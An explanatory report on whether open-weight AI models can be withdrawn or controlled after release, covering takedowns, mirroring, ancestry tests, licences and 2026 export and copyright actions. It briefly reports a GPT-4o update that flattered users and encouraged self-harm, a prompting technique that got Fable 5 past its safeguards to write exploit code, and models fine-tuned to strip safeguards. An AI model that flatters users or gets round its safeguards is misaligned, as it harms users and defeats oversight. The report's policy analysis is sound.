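# Whether open-weight AI models can be controlled or withdrawn after release, and what remote attestation and device control can do

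## Model weights, copies and what control would mean

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, stored in ordinary files that people can copy. Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China have published the weights of some of their models, and so have OpenAI and Amazon in the United States. Once the files are released, the developer cannot disable them.

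People dispute whether anyone else has such a switch or could build one. The candidates include takedowns by the websites that host the files, laws against possession or use, limits trained into the weights, encryption that only approved hardware can unlock, and checks built into personal computers or AI chips. Several of these rely on remote attestation, in which a device sends a remote party signed evidence of its hardware and software. People who want such controls worry that a model able to find flaws in software will also help those who want to break into it. Opponents object to anyone else deciding what may run on a computer they own. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people's ability to use and adapt these models without central control widens research and spreads power, but also makes the risks hard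 to manage.

### From training to a file on a disk

To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Anyone who has the weights, a program to do the arithmetic and enough memory can do this without the developer's permission or an internet connection.

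Customers use a hosted model, such as one of Anthropic's Claude models, by sending requests over the internet to a provider's servers, where the weights stay. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been released, so it can also be hosted, often by many providers at once. "Open-weight" does not mean the same as "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

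Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further to alter its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost, and produces a new set of files. This is so common that Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the website where most developers share their models.

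Quantisation is a cruder sort of change. It stores each weight with fewer bits, rounding the number off, so that the model fits on smaller hardware at some cost in quality. The size of the result follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters (here, another word for weights). At 16 bits each, they take up 1,506 billion bytes, which matches the 1.51-terabyte download size given in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many, but its download is only 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That works out to about 4.5 bits per weight. At 16 bits, the model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

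Both are mixture-of-experts models, so each fragment of text uses only some of the weights, about 40 billion in GLM-5.2 and 104 billion in Kimi K3, according to the latter's model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage needed, because the next fragment may use different weights. Inference also needs working memory beyond the weights, so the formula gives a minimum.

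Models of this size need a rack of specialised chips or a rented server, so there is usually a chip seller or cloud company that a government could approach. Small models can run on a personal computer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Willison (2026) was running it on a laptop in November.

### Hashes, encryption and signatures

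A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits, that a program computes from a file of any length. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A website can therefore use hashes to recognise exact copies of a model without comparing terabytes of data, but not fine-tuned or quantised copies, which have new hashes even when the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

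Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can recover it. A developer could distribute encrypted weights freely and keep the key. But with ordinary encryption, a processor can't multiply by a number it holds only in scrambled form, so a readable copy of the weights has to exist somewhere while the model runs. The developer's control then depends on who can read that processor's memory.

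To sign a file digitally, someone uses a secret key to compute a value from it, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the file is safe. An unsigned model runs as well as a signed one unless software on the machine blocks it.

### Two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got around its safeguards. They got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

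The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that same day. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one.

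The directive's legal basis was odd. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for some kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the directive covered foreign nationals of every country. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

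Neither provision settles whether a customer who sends a prompt and gets a reply has received an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could answer that access amounts to release, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can work back from it to the source code with effort. If that possibility doesn't make object code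 a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat session one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government, finding its authority plausible but the facts unclear. One litigant sued on 23 June, and the government dropped the controls a week later. The Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights themselves would probably count as a release, but how export law treats weights that are already public is a separate question.

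Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers did not have to install anything, but they could not decline the change, which also caused more false alarms in routine coding work.

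It is less clear how much capability the shutdown denied to anyone. Anthropic gave the exploit task from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all eight, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, the day after the directive. It released the weights on 16 June, according to both Willison and NVIDIA's model catalogue, under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the open release to 13 June and describe it as the market's reply to the directive. But a model of 753 billion parameters can't be trained in a few days, so the directive can have affected at most the timing and marketing of the release. The marketing did fit the moment, since Z.ai's page for the model on Hugging Face,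 *GLM 5.2 FP8*, promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

Suppose a government had sent Z.ai a letter like Anthropic's on 17 June. Z.ai could have closed its own service and deleted its download page. But by then Willison was using GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' servers, and nine providers were offering the model there.

### Five things that "control" can mean

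People who argue about whether anyone can control an open-weight model often mean different things by "control". They may mean erasing every copy, stopping new copies, preventing use, changing the model's behaviour, or knowing who uses it. A host has all five kinds of control to some degree, while a publisher of weights gives up nearly all of them, though not all in the same way.

Erasing every copy is the most demanding form of control. A host can do it if nobody has stolen the weights, because every copy is on machines it owns or rents. A publisher can delete only its own files. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to keep people from using and sharing existing copies.

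A host has to keep the weights file secure to prevent new copies, which is sometimes hard. Even then, a rival can use distillation to reproduce part of the model's ability without access to the file. When a publisher releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can share further copies. The publisher can take down its own page and ask other websites to remove their copies, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect private copies.

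A clear example of preventing use came in June 2026, when a letter arrived in the early evening and the models were off for everyone by night. A host can also cut off a single account or region. A publisher can write a prohibition into its licence, but this deters only people who fear a lawsuit and doesn't technically prevent anyone from running the model.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is clearest when a developer wants to change a model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and could not take back. OpenAI can publish an improved version, but users can keep the old one. Filters that come with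 the weights don't help much, because users can leave them out. Anyone who has the files can also change the model's behaviour, and some people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Hosts keep records of who uses a model, but their knowledge has gaps. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate attacks on the safeguards, yet it could not tell which of its customers were American. The publisher of an open-weight model has little beyond download counts. Casper and colleagues give more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* counted 410,100 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release on 4 September 2026. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model, because an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly and a single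 download may supply a whole company.

Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down only until the weights become public. In Zhang's scheme, adapted in part from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), open-weight release is irreversible. Zhang concludes that this makes safety work before release more important, because the developer cannot redo it afterwards.

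That is right about the developer but a little too strong about everyone else. The nine companies offering GLM-5.2 in June were hosts, and each controlled its own service. A government that persuaded all nine to stop offering the model would have cut off the many users who lacked the hardware to run 1.5 terabytes of weights themselves, but not those who had it.

### The arithmetic of surviving copies

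A small calculation gives a feel for how demanding it is to erase every copy. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy each, and that some campaign deletes any given copy with probability 0.99, which would be an astonishing success rate. Suppose also that the fate of one copy has no bearing on the fate of another. The chance that none survives is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, or about 0.004%

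That is one chance in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive. To have even odds of eliminating every copy, the campaign could miss no more than about one in 1,440. If each of those 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 were a separate copy, the limit would be about one in 590,000.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that each copy is deleted independently, because a single cause can remove many copies together. The copies may all be stored with one cloud company, or on devices that take their updates from one manufacturer. Suppose that such a measure deletes all 1,000 copies half the time, and otherwise deletes each copy with probability 0.98. Any given copy still has a 99% chance of deletion, but the chance that none survives is now 50%, more than ten thousand times higher than before. The best reason to take device-level controls seriously as a means of recall is that they would make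 the copies more likely to survive or be deleted together.

Other departures from the assumptions make the campaign less likely to succeed. Some holders are more determined than others to keep their copies. If 990 don't care and always lose their copy, while ten are determined and never do, the average removal rate is still 99%, but the chance of erasing every copy is zero. The determined holders are also the ones a government would most want to reach. The number of copies can also grow, and a single surviving copy that doubles ten times becomes 1,024.

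A 99% deletion rate would still have some value. Ten private copies are much harder for a newcomer to find than a public download page, and that difficulty may be enough for some purposes.

### How far open models trail the best hosted ones

How much control matters depends on what open-weight models can do, and by late 2026 they were only months behind proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a benchmark index built for comparison over time and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A proprietary model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 points and was 177 days behind.

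Other measurements are similar. The Hugging Face survey put the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网. In September, Mozilla cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and got 4.4 months from its own analysis of how long a task models can complete. Casper and colleagues, relying on work from 2024 and 2025, had reported six to twelve months. The lag seems to have shrunk, although the methods differ too much for a clean comparison.

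If that pattern holds, people will be able to download a model in the first half of 2027 that is as good as the best hosted model of December 2026. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Permanent controls would have held back that level of ability for a few months, until somebody published weights to match. These figures may understate the gap because they compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves.

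## What taking a model down from a host achieves

The simplest way to withdraw an open-weight model is to delete it from the website where people download it. Either the developer or the company that runs the site can do this in minutes. Both have done it often enough since 2023 to show how much difference it makes.

### The routes a copy can take

A developer usually publishes weights in a repository, a page on a host such as Hugging Face that holds the files and a description of them. Other people's programs download the files from it automatically, so deleting the repository breaks those programs as well as any links to the page. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted a warning that advised people whose software relied on it to use another one.

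Copies elsewhere don't depend on the original address. Some are mirrors, unaltered copies that other people or hosts put up. Others are fine-tuned or quantised derivatives, usually in other people's repositories. People also share weights peer-to-peer, sending pieces of the file directly to one another and using hashes to check that each piece is genuine. No company stores the whole file for them, so no company can delete it. Other copies are on private disks, and nobody can list them.

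A model taken down from its host can still be available through companies that sell inference. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, points out that cloud services may keep their own stored copy of the weights. A service with its own copy no longer needs the host, so each one needs a separate takedown request.

Deleting a model from a host leaves its derivatives available, and these account for a large share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimated that fine-tuned models took 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further general training 16%, and quantised ones 4%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 models from which people had built others, and found that 1,612 of them, nearly 5%, had already been deleted.

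10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 from which people had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also counted 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models, or about 2.4 for each original. It concludes that deleting an original removes only "one node in a mirrored distribution graph".

The number of repackagings per original varies widely around that average, though. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 repackagings, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged fewer than two. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackagings. One of them, with 936, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, which removed 11% of the repackagings at once. A host that removes the big repackagers as well as the originals can do much more than the "one node" picture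 suggests, at least on its own site.

### Withdrawals from 2023 to 2026

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a peer-to-peer link to the whole package on a message board. Users promptly put the model on hosting sites and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In March, CyberScoop described the model as easy to download through a variety of peer-to-peer links.

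One of those requests covered hundreds of repositories. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, a firm acting for Meta (2023) wrote to GitHub, a code-sharing site, about one repository that, judging by its name, held a tool for downloading the weights. The firm alleged that most of the repository's forks, which are copies made with GitHub's own copying function, also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories, which it could do because it records which repository is a fork of which. Nobody keeps such a record for peer-to-peer copies, and the notice did not affect them.

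Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024, but the speed made little difference. Its researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. OctoAI, a company that sold inference, had also started offering it. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity test and published the results.

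Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer when Runway, the company that had published it, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. Researchers at Stanford had found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train the model, and the two campaigners who wrote IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) had asked hosts why they still offered it. Hugging Face said that it had not taken the model down. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. At least one other host kept the model, along with hundreds of derivatives.

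This is the only withdrawal here with download counts from both before and after. The original had more than 6 million downloads in the month before its removal. Volunteers had posted a replacement copy by 7 September, nine days after the removal. The copy's listing showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025. Since the figure fell, it must count recent downloads rather than a running total. If it covers a month, as the earlier figure did, the copy was getting about 63% of the original's downloads after eight months and 39% after more than a year. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, as people moved to newer image generators. Automated downloads inflate all three figures, but the programs making them also had to be switched to the new address.

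The largest removal came in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. Users had made sexual images with these models without consent. The site cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Most such models are adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a larger image generator. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had found more than 34,000 of them on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804, or 15% of everything it surveyed on the site.

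Civitai gave uploaders some notice before it deleted anything, and users had begun saving copies even earlier, when the company first hinted at new rules. By July, 404 Media had found over 5,000 of the banned models on another large host, under names like "Test model". Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so about one in ten had resurfaced on that host within two months. That share is a minimum because it leaves out copies on other sites and private disks. People presumably saved the popular models first, so the ban may have made many obscure ones hard to find.

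A similar rush had happened a month before, after Civitai tightened its safety rules on 23 April 2025. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that the big hosts prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. Of the such models that appeared on one archive in April, 79% arrived the day after the change. Uploads of new harmful models to Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

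Wang and colleagues found 23,947 harmful models on eight hosts and reported that 41% were mirrored across sites. They counted each copy as a separate model, so the 41% is the share of listings that are copies, and 85% of those copies were in a single archive. Of the archive's 8,318 listings, 997 were for models that Civitai had removed but people could still get.

That is 12%. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that members of one online community shared through an archive, and found that the original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, yet these could still be downloaded. The difference in samples explains much of the gap, because people have more reason to share an archive link when the original page is gone.

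Removals in 2026 have been on a smaller scale. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the platform had held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many of these were still there, so removing one model did little to reduce the options of someone who wanted help with an attack.

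### How hosts decide what to remove

Hosts follow no common rule when deciding whether to take a model down. A host may act on a copyright notice, a court order or its own terms of use, which leave it a lot of discretion. Hugging Face deleted models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept ones that imitated Joe Biden's, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. In an earlier dispute, recorded in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, the company received a request to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5. It labelled the repository as having disputed rights, said it was waiting for a formal legal request, and later removed the label.

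Hosts also depend heavily on users to report problems, but users can report only what they recognise. The host that received the banned Civitai models already prohibited sexual content made without consent. After the news site Transformer sent it a list of addresses in July 2025, it removed only some of the models and left the main uploaders' accounts open. A visitor who came across a file called "Test model" would have had no reason to report it. Wang and colleagues traced part of the archive's collection to 942 repositories on a single host, and 80% of them had no description or an empty one.

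Those repositories came from only 424 accounts, though, and three quarters of them held files from several different models. An archive that looks like many independent copies may therefore depend on one company's storage, and that company could delete much of it at once if it knew which files to look for. The archive has no published content policy or takedown procedure, so asking it to remove a listing may be pointless.

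### Recognising a copy

Exact hashes work surprisingly well for finding re-uploaded models. 404 Media found them using a spreadsheet of everything Civitai had deleted, which included each file's hash. The host could have checked its own files against the same list without judging what the models were for. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share the hashes of models they remove, so that each host knows when another deletes a model. Hash matching suits archives particularly well because archivists want to preserve the original file and even catalogue it by its hash.

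Any change to a file gives it a new hash, so anyone can avoid a hash match by altering the file. Quantising a model also changes its hash, even when the person doing it isn't trying to avoid a match. A list of the original files' hashes would miss practically all of the 8,164 repackagings that 10a Labs counted.

A host can instead compare the weights themselves. In the simplest version, it treats each model as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

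similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists pair by pair and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out their overall sizes. Identical models score 1. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by 1% of their overall size, in a direction unrelated to where they started, the score is about 0.99995. Rounding errors of 10% from quantisation would still leave it at about 0.995. Two separately trained models with a billion weights each would score within about 0.0001 of zero if their weights behaved like independent random numbers centred on zero. Real weights don't fit that assumption exactly, but the gap between altered copies and separately trained models is still very large.

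Someone can defeat this simple test too by consistently reordering a neural network's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but means the two lists of numbers no longer line up. Serious methods have to allow for such changes. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and other methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone. The tree can have many levels, and each deleted ancestor leaves a gap in it. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, only 55% of language models were one step from the root of their tree, and over 5% were at least five steps away.

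A model's ancestry isn't enough for a host to decide whether to remove it. A model stripped of its safeguards is still very similar to the permitted original, so the host can't use a high similarity score to tell a harmful copy from a harmless one. Testing for ancestry is most useful when the original is banned, though even then some of its descendants may be harmless. The host may have to run an adapter to find out whom it depicts.

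Watermarking hides a signal in the model before release and is meant to make identification easier. Some watermarks depend on a special procedure for choosing each fragment of text, which users who have the weights can replace. More durable ones are in the weights. The developer may train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and test for it later. Casper and colleagues note that it is still hard to make a watermark robust without making it noticeable. Developers also can't add one to copies that people already have.

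Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint product of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that people can defeat ancestry tests and watermarks with some effort. They still expect both methods to make anonymous misuse harder and to help investigators trace a model afterwards. A host could run these checks on every upload, but would miss models that people run at home without uploading them.

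### Which kinds of control a takedown gives, and for how long

Of the five kinds of control, a takedown mainly affects the making of new copies, which it slows more than it stops. The delay was short in every well-documented case. Copies of WizardLM-2 were online within hours of its release. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a replacement page within nine days, and Civitai's users started saving models before the deletions began. People who knew where to look may have noticed no interruption. The delay lasts longer for someone who searches by name and gives up when nothing appears, and longest for models so obscure that nobody saved them. The delay's value depends on whom the takedown is meant to stop.

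Taking a model down from a host prevents its use only if inference companies also stop offering it, and only by customers who lack suitable hardware of their own. Wang and colleagues checked two companies that sold access to image models and found 3,930 entries for harmful ones, 3,928 of them at one company. That company could have ended nearly all of this access by removing its entries, until it reversed the decision or a competitor began offering the models.

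Taking a model down from a host does not let the publisher erase existing copies or change how they behave. It probably also makes it harder to know who uses the model, because the publisher loses even its download counter, and the copies that replace the original may have names that don't identify it.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that hosts should put more effort into stopping harmful models from being published than into deleting them later. Developers can also delay publication. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first arranged for selected security partners to test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai issued its statement about the release on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 4 September, so it could still have withheld them during those three weeks.

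## Licences, copyright and recall orders

A takedown affects only the company that stores the file. The law can in principle also make it unlawful for people who downloaded a model to keep or run it. But legislators wrote most of the available laws to deal with pirated works, unsafe products or misused personal data. These laws work much better against a developer than against someone who already has a copy.

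### Licences

A licence is permission from a rights holder to do something the law would otherwise forbid. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. The licence lists no forbidden uses and has no termination clause. Apache 2.0, another common choice, makes the copyright permission expressly perpetual and irrevocable. Users can lose only their patent permission, and only if they sue someone claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such licences mainly cover copyright and redistribution and do not restrict particular applications.

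A developer who regrets releasing a model under the Apache licence can put stricter terms on the next version, but the Apache licence still covers the original. The MIT licence doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", and lawyers have argued about whether a developer could revoke it. A developer who tried would have to persuade a court that people who had relied on the permission should lose it.

Meta kept more control over its Llama models. The licence for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbids certain uses, including military ones, and requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release to get separate permission. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, which is meant to bind later recipients too. If a user breaks the terms, Meta may terminate the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it.

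Even this is much weaker than a power of recall. Meta can terminate the licence of someone who breaches it, but the termination clause gives it no right to make everyone else delete the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Termination changes only the user's legal position. The file stays on the disk, and the program that runs it can do so without a valid licence. To enforce the termination, Meta would have to learn of the breach, identify the user and win a case in a court whose orders the user has reason to obey.

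A large company would probably delete its copy, because it has assets to lose and employees who might report it. Other users have less to fear. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Llama for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that licence terms are often hard to enforce.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

A person who gets a Llama model from a friend, without the licence, may never have agreed to anything, in which case Meta could not sue them for breach of contract. Meta would need a right it can enforce without a contract, most obviously copyright, but it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

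The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that American copyright requires some creativity, not just hard work, and a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that it requires a human author. Engineers choose a model's design, training data and training settings, but an algorithm then sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A developer could compare this to photography, where a person makes the creative choices and a machine records the result. The comparison is strained, because a photographer has a good idea of how the picture will look, while engineers cannot predict the value of any particular weight.

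European law has a separate right for databases, which protects a substantial investment in collecting or checking their contents even if no creativity was involved. But the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2004 that investment in creating the data doesn't count, and training creates the weights, so the right probably doesn't cover them. British law might give developers more protection, because it covers some computer-generated works that have no human author and treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author.

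Developers have acted as if they own the weights. In 2023 Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice asserting rights in LLaMA, and GitHub disabled the repositories. This did not establish that Meta owned the weights, because American law gives hosts a strong incentive to comply with such notices without testing the claim. If a court found that copyright does not protect weights, Meta's licence terms would bind only people who had accepted them. Trade-secret law would be little help with a model the developer had deliberately published, because it protects only what the owner has kept secret.

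### Whether a model can be an infringing copy

Photographers, songwriters and publishers complain that developers trained models on their work without permission. Most of that dispute is about the training. It matters for recall only if the finished weights are themselves an unlawful copy of the work, because every download would then make another unlawful copy.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, argued something close to this against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It then relied on rules against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which exist partly to stop people from importing pirated goods made abroad. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide whether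 those rules covered model weights.

Stability argued that only a physical object could be an infringing copy. The judge disagreed, reasoning that authors would otherwise lose protection whenever people traded copies electronically. But she held that an infringing copy must, at some point, have contained a copy. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only during the brief time it held part of a computer game. Getty lost on this point because Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's photographs but had never stored them.

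The judge also made findings in case she was wrong about the law. She found that downloading Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face to a computer in Britain counted as importing it, whether the importer was Stability or the user, and that this had happened many times, perhaps millions. Using the model through Stability's hosted service, on servers abroad, was not importation, because the user never received a copy. If a higher court reverses her on the meaning of "infringing copy", a developer that published its weights could be liable, while one that kept them on foreign servers would not be.

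Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge who granted it wrote of "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). Even a complete victory for Getty would not affect many copies, because the import rule exempts private and domestic use, and anyone else is liable only if they knew or had reason to believe that the copy was infringing.

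The Munich Regional Court reached a very different result a week after the High Court's judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that users could extract them. It held that this made the models themselves reproductions, even though they store the words as probability values rather than text. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, and that an appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court.

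The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. It ordered Suno to stop storing six musical works as parameters inside its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. Each violation carries a penalty of up to €250,000. Suno can appeal, but GEMA can enforce the orders in the meantime if it deposits €150,000 as security for each order.

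These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs and argued that this didn't matter, whereas GEMA set out to prove that the songs were in the model. In either country, a future claimant's chances might depend on showing that the model memorised the work. The Munich court stressed that not all models memorise their training data.

Proving that a model has memorised a work can take some effort. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's generator the original lyrics, a title and a style of music, without describing the melody. One song came out in recognisable form after four identical prompts, while another took 176. Using this reasoning against an open-weight model would require repeating such a test on that model, and perhaps on each fine-tuned version, since further training can change what a model has memorised.

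The EU's highest court may not decide soon whether training a language model on press articles infringes the publisher's rights. A Hungarian court asked it to rule on this in *Like Company v Google*. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the judges to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the claimant's articles. The Court doesn't have to follow that advice, but often does.

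OpenAI and Suno both host their models, so they can comply by retraining them, or by moving the weights out of Germany and blocking German users. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this with copies it has already released. If the Munich reasoning holds, each download in Germany would be a new reproduction, but GEMA would still have to find the people responsible. German copyright law lets a rights holder demand that an infringer destroy the unlawful copies it owns or possesses and recall unlawful copies from distribution, unless this would be disproportionate. A court might well find it disproportionate to destroy a general-purpose model over the lyrics of nine songs.

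### Court orders and regulators' orders to destroy models

Under American copyright law, a judge may also order a losing defendant to destroy infringing copies and the "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced", a phrase that originally brought to mind printing plates and film negatives. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for this remedy against every model that incorporates its work.

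Copyright claimants may prefer money to the destruction of a model. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not its models.

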